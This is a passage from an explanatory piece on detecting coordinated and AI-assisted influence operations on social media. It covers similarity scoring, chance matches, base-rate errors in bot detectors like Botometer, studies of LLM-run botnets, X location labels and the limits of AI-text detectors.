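Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two accounts' lists of weights. If w<sub>ik</sub> is the weight of item k in account i's list, or zero if the account never shared it, then:

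$$\text{similarity}(i,j)=\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}\,w_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_{ik}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k w_{jk}^2}}$$

The numerator grows with each item the two accounts have in common. The denominator corrects for accounts that share so many items that they overlap with almost everyone. The result ranges from 0, when the accounts have no items in common, to 1, when their lists are identical.

For example, suppose two accounts each post the front-page story and two obscure links. If they have the story and one obscure link in common, their similarity is 0.50. If they have only the story in common, it is 0.005. Without the weights, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33, and people who had merely read the same front page would look suspicious.

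Researchers can use timing from the first step. In a study of the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019, Fabio Giglietto and colleagues looked for groups of pages that posted the same links within a short time of each other. Before the 2024 US election, Luca Luceri, Federico Cinus and others extended detection to several platforms, including Telegram. Covering several platforms matters because an operation may use each one for a different job.

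Nizzoli's team, which included Cresci, applied the similarity method to the British tweets. The team started with the most influential users because comparing every user with every other would have meant nearly 700 billion pairs. It then computed similarities, filtered the network and found clusters, giving each user a coordination score on a continuous scale. Later work on the same tweets needed a yes-or-no label, so it counted users as coordinated if their similarity to at least one other user was in the top 1 percent of scores.

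The trouble with a rule like that is that every data set has a top 1 percent, including one in which nobody is coordinating.

### How many matches happen by chance

Imagine 10,000 accounts that have nothing to do with one another. Each shares 20 links, picked at random from 1,000 equally popular ones. Two given accounts will have 0.4 links in common on average, and the probability that they have exactly k in common is:

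$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{980}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}}$$

Adding the probabilities for five or more shared links gives about 2.4 in 100,000. An investigator who looked at just two accounts and found five links in common would have good reason to be suspicious. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs will share five or more links by chance. More than a fifth of the accounts will belong to at least one such pair.

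| Links in common, at least | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 314,000 |
| 4 | 23,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 46 |
| 7 | 1 |

The right threshold therefore depends on how many pairs the investigator has searched. Among 100 of these accounts there are only 4,950 pairs, and the expected number that share five links is about 0.1. Among 10,000 accounts, a threshold of five would produce far too many false matches, while a threshold of eight would almost never produce one. The top 1 percent of pairs among those 10,000 accounts would be about 500,000 pairs, made up of every pair that shares three or more links and many that share only two.

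Clusters of matching accounts are better evidence than pairs. At a threshold of five, chance produces mostly isolated pairs and short chains, and on average fewer than one trio in which all three accounts match each other. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for ten accounts that all match each other.

Real links aren't equally popular, so instead of simply using this table, an investigator can shuffle the real data. A program randomly reassigns the links, keeping the number each account shared and the number of times each link appeared, then counts the pairs of accounts that pass the threshold. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real data contain 1,300 matching pairs and the shuffled versions usually contain about 1,200, chance could explain most of the matches. It could explain almost none of them if the shuffled versions usually contained about three. A news report that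 researchers found "hundreds of coordinated accounts" is hard to assess unless it also gives the number the same method would find among independent accounts.

### Why fans and activists look coordinated

Shuffling can rule out luck, but it makes the accounts' choices independent, and real people's choices aren't. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 accounts belong to fans of one candidate, who each pick their 20 links from the 100 that her supporters are reading that month. Even if they have never heard of each other, about 36 percent of the pairs among them, or about 7,300 pairs, will share five or more links. That is six times as many as arose by chance among all 10,000 accounts, and these pairs will form a dense cluster.

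People who follow the news can also look coordinated, in both what they post and when. When a war starts, thousands of them post about it within minutes. In the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis studied, one forward in ten came within about two minutes of the original post. Activists may even agree to post the same message at a set time, such as noon.

Researchers could easily confuse these groups with an operation in the British election data. Nizzoli's team collected tweets partly by searching for hashtags that committed supporters use, such as #VoteLabour and #VoteConservative, so much of the coordination could be ordinary campaigning. Di Marco and colleagues use the term "coordinated behavior", without the word "inauthentic", because they can't establish from the data whether the accounts were genuine.

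Showing that coordinated accounts are also deceptive takes a different kind of evidence. An investigator can look for it in behavior unrelated to the subject the accounts have in common. Fans of a candidate share her links, but they support different football teams, live in different towns and sleep at different hours. If twelve accounts that share her links also promote the same obscure cryptocurrency and stop posting on the same holidays, a common interest in the candidate is not enough to explain their behavior.

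Account histories also help, because a real supporter's account usually has a past that fits the person. Graphika found a Philippine culture account posting about Trump, which is a strange history for a fan. Activists can often point to a public appeal asking people to post the message, while deceptive operators have to hide their coordination. But a missing appeal proves little, since many honest groups organise in private chats. Usually only the platform can see the best evidence, such as a shared device or login.

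Comparing suspected accounts with random users makes almost any political group look abnormal. The control groups in the archive of suspended accounts offer a fairer comparison because they consist of people who discussed the same topics at the same time.

### When an LLM rewords every post

Many of these methods need accounts to share something identical, but an LLM can give every account its own wording. In *BotSim* (2025), Boyu Qiao and colleagues simulated a botnet run by an LLM and found that detectors trained on older data became less accurate. These detectors scored accounts one at a time, so the result doesn't show whether the accounts would still stand out as a group.

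To test groups, Antonakaki and Ioannidis needed data in which they knew for certain who was coordinating. Real platforms almost never provide this, so the researchers made their own. They collected 1.07 million messages between March and August 2025 from 195 public Telegram channels, which are one-way feeds. The channels mostly covered world politics and the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. The researchers then had an LLM write fictional campaigns and mixed these into the real messages on their own computers, without posting anything.

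Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. As cover, each channel posted ten ordinary messages a day in the style of a real one. It also posted one to four messages that pushed an invented story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The 20 campaign designs differed in wording, timing, links and number of posts, and the LLM wrote each campaign three times.

Five detectors then searched for the campaigns. Four looked, respectively, for identical text, identical links, similar words, and posts in the same two-minute slots. The fifth looked for similar meaning, using a language model that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. This detector matched two posts if the cosine similarity of their lists was at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other.

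For all but the timing detector, the score for a pair of channels was the number of matching posts divided by √(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>), where n<sub>i</sub> and n<sub>j</sub> are the two channels' post counts. This has the same form as the cosine formula when every item has equal weight. Without this division, big news channels that covered the same events ranked above the campaigns.

The table gives results for campaigns of ten channels. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

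| Campaign | Identical text | Identical link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over hours, with a common link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
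| Half in Russian, spread over hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, vague story, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Searches for identical text, links or timing each worked only against campaigns that left that particular trace. Searching for similar wording worked in part, but did worse with small campaigns and vague stories. Searching for similar meaning found every campaign that posted its story four times a day, including those in two languages. So rewording alone doesn't hide a campaign that posts often, because its channels still have to keep making the same point.

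Quiet campaigns were much harder to find, and the 0.94 in the last row is misleading. The campaign channels scored higher than most real channels, but not higher than the real channels that most resembled each other. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average. When each campaign channel also restated the story in its own borrowed voice, that average fell to 0.3.

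Lowering the threshold catches more of the campaign but also more real channels. To find eight of the ten channels in that hardest campaign, the meaning detector also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones, or as many as 32 channels. It wrongly flagged 29 percent of the channels that compile open-source intelligence, 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. The word detector, by contrast, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The percentages are rough because the groups are small, but a community whose members all repeat the same few sources clearly risks being mistaken for a campaign.

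A real operation may be harder to catch than these. The invented channels were new and had only two weeks of history, while a real operator might use old accounts, human writers or a mixture of tactics. The cover messages also drew on the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state media, which could have made the campaign channels resemble each other even when they weren't pushing the story. That probably didn't help the detectors much, since the quiet campaigns used similar cover messages and still went undetected.

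TeleTwin is named after another part of the study, a simulated copy of Telegram. An LLM wrote posts for 100 of the real channels, using their posts from March to May as a guide, while the simulation replayed the real messages from 20 official and state media channels. The simulation followed events fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between its daily number of messages about the conflict and the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the June war, its output on the conflict rose only 2.2-fold, while the real channels' output rose 10.6-fold.

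When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed campaigns inside this copy, every detector failed. The meaning detector scored between 0.57 and 0.61, barely better than guessing. This was partly because the campaign channels posted far more cover material than before, but mainly because the simulated channels, all written by one model, were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so the whole population looked like a campaign. The result suggests that detection by meaning will get harder as more sincere users let chatbots write their posts. It doesn't mean that detection is about to fail on real platforms, because real people use a variety of models and still write much of their own material.

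The simulation also reproduced the problem of the nurse in Atlanta. Some simulated channels with no part in a campaign saw its story in their feeds and retold it in their own words, and the meaning detector could not distinguish them from the channels that started it. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 independent channels, 11 of which had picked up the story this way.

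## Telling bots, sockpuppets and sincere users apart

A group of accounts that act together may include some run by software, some by hired staff and some by people who believe what they post, and an investigator has to work out which are which. For years researchers mostly relied on bot detectors, programs that score how automated an account looks. The best known is Botometer, which a team at Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot. Some widely quoted figures came from it, including an estimate that "social bots" wrote 19 percent of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election.

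### How a bot detector works

Developers build a bot detector from accounts already labelled as bots or humans. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that the public training data for one detector, Botometer, contained 57,155 labelled bots and 30,853 labelled humans in 2019. The developers then describe each account with numbers, called features. Botometer uses more than 1,000, covering the account's profile, friends and hours of activity, and the language and emotion of its posts.

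Next, a learning program looks for combinations of features that separate bots from humans. Botometer uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. One tree might check whether an account is less than a month old, then whether it posts a hundred times a day, then whether it ever replies to anyone, before classifying it as a bot or a human. The more trees classify the account as a bot, the higher its score, which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers who want a count choose a threshold, most often 0.5, and treat every account above it as a bot.

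Bot detection works very well in the laboratory. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version. On this measure, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used for their Telegram detectors, 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

But the score only measures how much an account resembles accounts that people had labelled as bots. It can't pick out sockpuppets, because people operate them. Even a perfect bot detector should give a low score to "Dale", the retired electrician played by a young man in an office abroad, and to "Jenna Abrams", the Internet Research Agency persona who tweeted as @Jenn_Abrams. The score also doesn't show who is behind an account. A foreign ministry's contractor and a shoe shop may look identical if they use the same scheduling software.

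Some of the labels in Botometer's training data were also poor. The largest group of "bots" came from a collection of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who gathered them never said they were automated. Other accounts were labelled bots because they joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers quickly.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

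Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 accounts, of which 2 percent, or 200, are fake. Her detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real users. It therefore flags 180 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 real users, so only 27 percent of the 670 flagged accounts are fake.

In general, let b be the base rate, the share of accounts under study that really are fake. Let c be the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of real users that it wrongly flags. Then:

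$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 accounts, with a detector that always catches 90 percent of the fakes.

| Base rate | Share of real users wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 79% |

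Catching more fakes would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 200 fakes in the original example, that share would rise from 27 to 29 percent. Cutting false alarms by 90 percent instead would raise it to 79 percent.

If the investigator simply counted alarms, she would also overestimate the total, reporting that 6.7 percent of the accounts were fake when the true figure was 2 percent. She could correct for this if she knew both error rates exactly: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But she has to estimate those rates from tests on other accounts. If she thought the detector wrongly flagged 6 percent of real users when the true rate was 5 percent, her corrected estimate would be 0.8 percent.

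Botometer's makers tried to account for the base rate by adding a second number, the "complete automation probability", which assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the 15 percent came from an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked those results by hand. If only 2 percent of the accounts in a study are bots, rather than 15 percent, an account that Botometer rates as 76 percent likely to be automated has about a 27 percent chance of being automated.

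### What researchers found when they checked

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer mostly on accounts that were easy to classify as human or bot. The human accounts included those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bot accounts described themselves as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also used a set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled, and recorded scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

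Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for American politicians and mostly English-language bots, but only 0.76 for German politicians and German-language bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, and measured roughly what share of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, averaged over different thresholds. Botometer scored 0.79 on the American set, 0.50 on all the accounts together and 0.27 on the German set, which contained just 27 bots. Guessing would score 0.15. Botometer's scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one day and a human another.

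Gallwitz and Kreil had run a similar test on Congress in April 2018, when Botometer scored 47 percent of the members on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 that had fallen to 0.4 percent. They suspect that Botometer's makers had added the members' accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the 0.93 that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured that spring overstates how well Botometer works. Botometer did worse with other people in May 2019, wrongly flagging 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 18 percent of Reuters journalists and 36 percent of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61 percent of the bots in the Botwiki directory.

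Some politicians and journalists have staff or software that schedules their posts, so a high score might reflect how their accounts are actually run. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore also checked ordinary accounts. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had found that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil classified 51.8 percent, or 270,572 accounts, as bots. They took every 2,500th of these accounts and examined the resulting 109 by hand, checking the timing of posts, the apps that sent them and the conversations the accounts had. They found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

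If the 109 accounts checked were as good as a random sample, finding no social bots among them means that up to about 2.7 percent of the 270,572 flagged accounts, or 7,300, could still have been social bots. People also miss convincing bots. In a 2017 test by Stefano Cresci and colleagues, crowd workers correctly labelled social spambots less than 24 percent of the time. But sampling error and missed bots are nowhere near enough to justify the figure of 51.8 percent, and it isn't plausible that the share of bots had risen fivefold in 20 months.

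Some people whom Botometer flagged as bots had impressive academic and professional credentials. A quick check is therefore to look for a staff page or byline, which can show that a suspected account belongs to a real person. Not finding one is much weaker evidence that the account is fake, since many sincere users post under invented names and leave no trace elsewhere.

Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined why bot detectors that fail in the field do so well in the laboratory. They found that simple rules using only a few features did almost as well as elaborate detectors on most public data sets, and that detectors trained on some data sets did poorly on others. They concluded that the detectors were mostly learning how each data set had been put together. For example, if all the bots came from a 2010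 spam sweep and all the humans from a 2018 survey, a program could separate them by account age without learning anything about automation. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, also criticizes researchers for concentrating on algorithms and neglecting the data.

Botometer's makers warned in their first paper that its accuracy figure would overstate future performance because the training data were old, and they advised on their website against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Kai-Cheng Yang, Emilio Ferrara and Filippo Menczer recommended comparing the spread of scores between groups and checking some accounts by hand. This is a fair reply to researchers who misused the tool, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one particular account is a bot. Since Twitter withdrew free access to its data in 2023,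 Botometer has offered only scores based on older data.

### The quarrel over Twitter's 5 percent

In 2022 the number of fake accounts on Twitter became the subject of a legal fight over the company's $44 billion sale. Twitter had told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", the people who used Twitter on a given day and could be shown adverts. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company in April, but in May he said the deal was on hold because of the 5 percent figure and suggested that the real share was at least 20 percent.

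Much of the disagreement came from what each side counted. Twitter excluded accounts it knew to be automated from its count of monetizable users. Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, argued in a whistleblower complaint that the 5 percent therefore covered only the bots Twitter had included by mistake. Parag Agrawal, then the chief executive, said staff reviewed thousands of randomly chosen accounts by hand. They used private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the result.

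Musk's lawyers, using Botometer, said that spam bots made up 33 percent of "visible accounts" in the first week of July, but about 10 percent of monetizable users. Twitter replied that the same tool had recently rated Musk as highly likely to be a bot. Yang, who worked on Botometer, told the BBC that the 33 percent figure meant little to him because the court filing didn't give the threshold behind it. According to Twitter's lawyers, two firms Musk had hired put the share at 11 percent and 5.3 percent. Musk completed the purchase in October, so no court decided who was right.

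The share of accounts counted as bots can vary widely with the definition. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. Of these, 700 belong to people who visit every day, 40 belong to spammers who also visit every day, 160 are openly automated accounts that post weather or train times, and 100 are dormant fakes created to be sold as followers. Spammers make up 5.4 percent of the daily users. Spammers and dormant fakes together make up 14 percent of all accounts, and accounts that don't belong to ordinary people make up 30 percent. All three figures are correct, and a headline could call any of them the share of "bots".

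### Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that tracked posts from about 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the Washington think tank the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017. The Alliance said the accounts were linked to Russian influence efforts but kept the list secret. Journalists often used the dashboard to report what "Russian bots" were promoting.

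The list's makers described it more broadly, as including openly pro-Russian accounts, accounts run by troll factories, and people who amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not. Sincere users could therefore be on it by design.

Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list from the dashboard's requests for data. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi, whom Musk had given access to company records, published some of their emails. The staff had identified 644 accounts. Only 36 were registered in Russia, and many of those were connected to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Yoel Roth, who later became Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Taibbi also contacted people on the list and found ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, many of them conservatives.

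The Alliance replied that it had never claimed that all the accounts were bots or under Russian control, and that reporters had ignored its explanations. This is partly true. Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's creators, told BuzzFeed News in February 2018 that he was "not convinced on this bot thing". Twitter's figure of 36 is also a minimum, because Internet Research Agency staff routinely hid their location and Twitter had an interest in finding few Russians.

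Even with this defence, the dashboard wasn't a reliable measure of Russian activity. A hashtag could rise to the top because Russian operators were pushing it or because American conservatives on the list liked it, and readers couldn't tell which because the list was secret. Twitter's staff could have told them, but the emails show that the staff decided against a public confrontation.

### Detectors against accounts that an LLM runs

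Botometer's developers were also among the first to test it on accounts that used an LLM. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) studied fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that were discovered because they accidentally posted an LLM's refusal messages, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Botometer generally rated the accounts as human-like, which didn't surprise Yang and Menczer, because they had trained that version before ChatGPT existed. The accounts also linked to the same websites and interacted with one another, so a search for coordination could have found them.

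Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a harder test in *BotSim*. They took 1,907 real accounts from six news forums on Reddit and added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed the bots to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and to hide it among comments on other news. They also gave the bots posting habits that statistically matched those of real users. The bots posted only in a simulation, so no real Reddit user encountered them.

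The eleven detectors tested ranged in accuracy from 50.8 to 89.9 percent. The least accurate relied on text alone and did worse than a program that called every account human, which would have been right 66 percent of the time. The most accurate used both the text and the pattern of who replied to whom, and did slightly better than it had on Twibot-20, an older data set of ordinary Twitter bots. The results suggest that reading an account's posts has become a poor way to judge it, but that its relationships with other accounts remain useful. They don't support the idea that LLMs defeat every detector.

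Reported accuracy was much higher by April 2026. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profiles, behaviour and signs of AI-written text, and reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the BotSim accounts. Its detector was even more accurate, at 99 percent, when given only the profiles. Accuracy was 79.5 percent with only the posts, and 55 percent with only the sequence of posts, replies and reposts.

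Surprisingly, profiles alone were enough to identify bots designed to pass as human, most likely because of how the data set was built. Hays and colleagues gave the same explanation for older data sets. The real profiles came from Reddit and an LLM helped write the fake ones, so a program could learn to recognise that model's usernames and descriptions. A real operator who bought old accounts would not leave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on fox8, whose human accounts came from collections made years earlier, and it again did as well with profiles alone as with all the data combined.

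Even if TRACE-Bot's 97.5 percent carried over to a real platform, most of the accounts it flagged could be human. The published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.5 percent of humans, close to the 5 percent in the example above. If 2 percent of accounts on the platform were bots, about 31 percent of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

People are not reliable detectors either. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a private social network. The organisers recruited 225 Americans, of whom 86 took an active part, and added 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread a message without triggering a detector. The researchers scored people from 0 to 1, combining how many of their reports were right with how many bots they caught. Men scored 0.45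 and women 0.44, a difference that chance could explain. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and other participants 0.15. Combining people's reports with the software's predictions worked better than using either alone.

A quarter of the accounts in that experiment were bots, and participants knew to look for them, so people would probably do worse on X. Building bots may not help people spot them. Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026), in *On Capturing the Narrative*, ran a contest in which Australian students built LLM bots to sway a fictional election, and the students were no more confident afterwards that they could spot one.

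Operators have made their accounts less mechanical. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of X, found that fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as human users do when they sleep. If that is right, posting speed and hours of activity are now less useful for spotting fake accounts. On average, 86 percent of the accounts that the company's models flagged were correctly identified. The company counted up to 11,000 fake accounts per country at a time, so around 1,500 of those might be false positives.

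### What X's country labels can show

In November 2025, X introduced labels showing the country each account operates from, which outsiders had not been able to see before. The labels immediately showed that two popular political accounts, "TRUMP_ARMY_" and "IvankaNews_", operated from India and Nigeria respectively. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) mention both accounts and argue that the labels changed how people saw the posts by revealing that the accounts were inauthentic.

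A foreign location label on an X account doesn't by itself show that the account is deceptive. An account that says "proud Texan" and operates from Lagos has misrepresented itself, but a fan page with an American name may never have claimed to be in the United States. Its owner may only want money, as the owner of "Maga Nadine" in Morocco might, because X shares revenue with accounts that attract a lot of engagement. The label also doesn't show whether a person or software is posting.

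Some labels were wrong. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted that the data on where older accounts were created were unreliable, and X took that information down. X's label placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland. After critics accused him of faking his reports, he posted a video of himself in Gaza. People there often get online through foreign mobile plans, which can make their phones appear to be abroad. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country, cause the same problem.

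Mistakes like these can also protect an operation, because an operator abroad who uses an American connection may get an American label. Screenshots of labels can also mislead. One that circulated in the first days appeared to show the US Department of Homeland Security's account operating from Israel, but Bier said it was fake and that X had never displayed a location for accounts of that type. An investigator should check the live profile, note the date, and treat the country shown as a reason to investigate further.

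### People who fit no category

Paid commenters may post under their own names, with real photographs and histories. In a 2021 investigation for the Mozilla Foundation, Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo described Kenyans who earned about $10 to $15 for joining Twitter campaigns against judges and activists. Organisers sent them the hashtags and text over WhatsApp. Some paid commenters use sockpuppets, but those who post as themselves would pass a bot detector and an identity check. They deceive readers only about why they are posting, and the evidence of that is in their messages from organisers and their payments. Two Six Technologies would not count them, because its definition covers bots and people who pretend to be someone else.

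Operators can also use real people's names without their involvement. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote a think tank called the Burke Institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers linked to the institute said the affiliation was false. If they were right, checking only that the researchers existed would not have exposed the false affiliation.

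The staff of the Social Research Center worked for a Russian operation, apparently without knowing it. OpenAI described the case on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The centre presented itself as a research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators appeared to control it through an invented person and recruited people in the region to do research. Much of what it published seems to have been the employees' own work, and OpenAI concluded that they "had no idea" they were working for a Russian operation.

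Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, written with ChatGPT's help. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, although OpenAI found support for other claims, such as one about a hoax on schools in Peru. The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate the centre's achievements, but less reason to invent its employees' ignorance. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR quotes any of the employees.

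An employee who interviewed experts and shared the results under her own name was a sincere user, even though the centre that paid her was a front. Calling her a Russian agent would be a false positive. Questioning her would not have exposed the operation, because she could only have repeated what the invented person had told her. OpenAI found the connection through the operators' use of ChatGPT.

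## Showing that AI wrote the posts

Someone who suspects that AI wrote a post usually can't see the operator's chats, as OpenAI could with the Social Research Center, and has to rely on weaker evidence. The table ranks the main kinds from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Very little about a single post | Operators who ask for plainer writing |
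| AI-text detector | That a large set of posts differs from typical human writing | Most AI-written short posts |
| Inhuman speed | That software did the posting | Whether software also wrote the words; bots that post slowly |
| Prompt leak | That a model wrote that post, and sometimes which model and on what instructions | Operators who check their output |
| Match in an AI company's records | That a particular customer generated that text | Text from other companies' models or from the operator's own computer |

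None of the five shows that a government is involved.

### Style and guesswork

People often misjudge whether AI wrote a post, though many say they can recognise AI writing by its long dashes, emojis or tidy sentences. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people whether tweets came from a person or from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The participants were right 61 percent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 2,000 real tweets, accuracy fell to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

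The unmodified model's tweets showed some familiar signs of AI writing. They were longer than human tweets and contained far more emojis. Fine-tuning, which cost at most $26 per model, removed most of these differences.

A long dash in a post is poor evidence that AI wrote it, because plenty of people use them. Some operators also know to remove them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who sometimes told ChatGPT to leave them out. A Ghanaian news site published one of this user's articles after somebody had deleted the dashes without replacing them, which left the text garbled.

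### What detectors can do with a short post

Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable a text is, because AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. They use a language model to estimate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was to follow the ones before it, then average the results. But an average over a few tokens is unreliable, just as seven heads in ten tosses is weak evidence that a coin is biased, while 140 heads in 200 is strong evidence.

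Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to false alarms. Suppose a developer chooses a threshold that wrongly flags a share α of human passages that are n<sub>0</sub> tokens long. If human writing gets the same average score at every length, then at length n the detector will wrongly flag this share:

$$1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z<sub>1−α</sub> is 1.645 when α is 5 percent. If the threshold is set for 200-token texts, the formula predicts that the detector will wrongly flag 36 percent of 10-token human texts. In Janga and Zhan's test, Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, flagged 29 percent. Two simpler detectors flagged less than 2 percent because short human texts scored lower on them, but the same shift in scores makes them miss more AI text.

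Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept false alarms near 5 percent, but the detectors then missed most short AI texts. Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 59 percent of AI texts at 200 tokens, 22 percent at 50 and 11 percent at 10. Fifty tokens is roughly 40 words, a fairly long post on X. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 such posts, Binoculars would flag about 220 of them along with 450 human posts, so about two thirds of its alarms would be wrong. These tests used Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, and slang or typos could make social media posts even harder to classify. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about individuals based only on a short-text detector.

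Detectors made for social media can fail too. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports that one flagged 39.0 percent of AI-written posts about disasters and 37.8 percent of human ones. Fine-tuning the model that writes the posts defeats some detectors that otherwise work well. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero was 94.5 percent accurate on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o, but 49.4 percent accurate after the model was fine-tuned. Even a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets reached only 71.6 percent, and an investigator wouldn't have those tweets to train on.

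Accounts are easier to judge than posts because an investigator can average over many posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on text from LLMs that imitated particular Reddit and Telegram users, then tested the detectors on fox8, the network of Twitter bots from 2023. On single tweets, their best detector reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for existing detectors and 0.5 for guessing. When they averaged each account's scores, their best detector reached 0.99, and 20 tweets per account were enough for about 0.97.

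That is a large improvement, but fox8 is an easy test. Its bots had revealed that they used AI, and their model is now old. Its human tweets are also years older than its bot tweets, so a detector might partly be picking up differences between the two periods.

Yang and Menczer, who studied fox8 first, had already seen a similar method fail in practice. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, they scored each account's tweets with a detector that OpenAI has since withdrawn, then averaged the scores. This separated the fox8 bots from humans fairly well. They then applied the method to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it labelled 815 of them as bots. They examined the 250 highest scorers by hand, found only a few that looked suspicious, and couldn't firmly attribute even those to an LLM. Some accounts had scored highly because they had posted only one or two very short tweets.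 "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100, above the cutoff of 52.7.

Whether a post counts as AI-written also depends on the definition. A sincere user may write a post and ask a chatbot to correct the English, so correctly detecting AI in a post doesn't show that the account is fake. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that detectors need different tests depending on whether the aim is to find any AI involvement or only text that is mostly AI-generated. It found that even Pangram, a detector trained to avoid false positives, produced many.

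### Posts that arrive too fast

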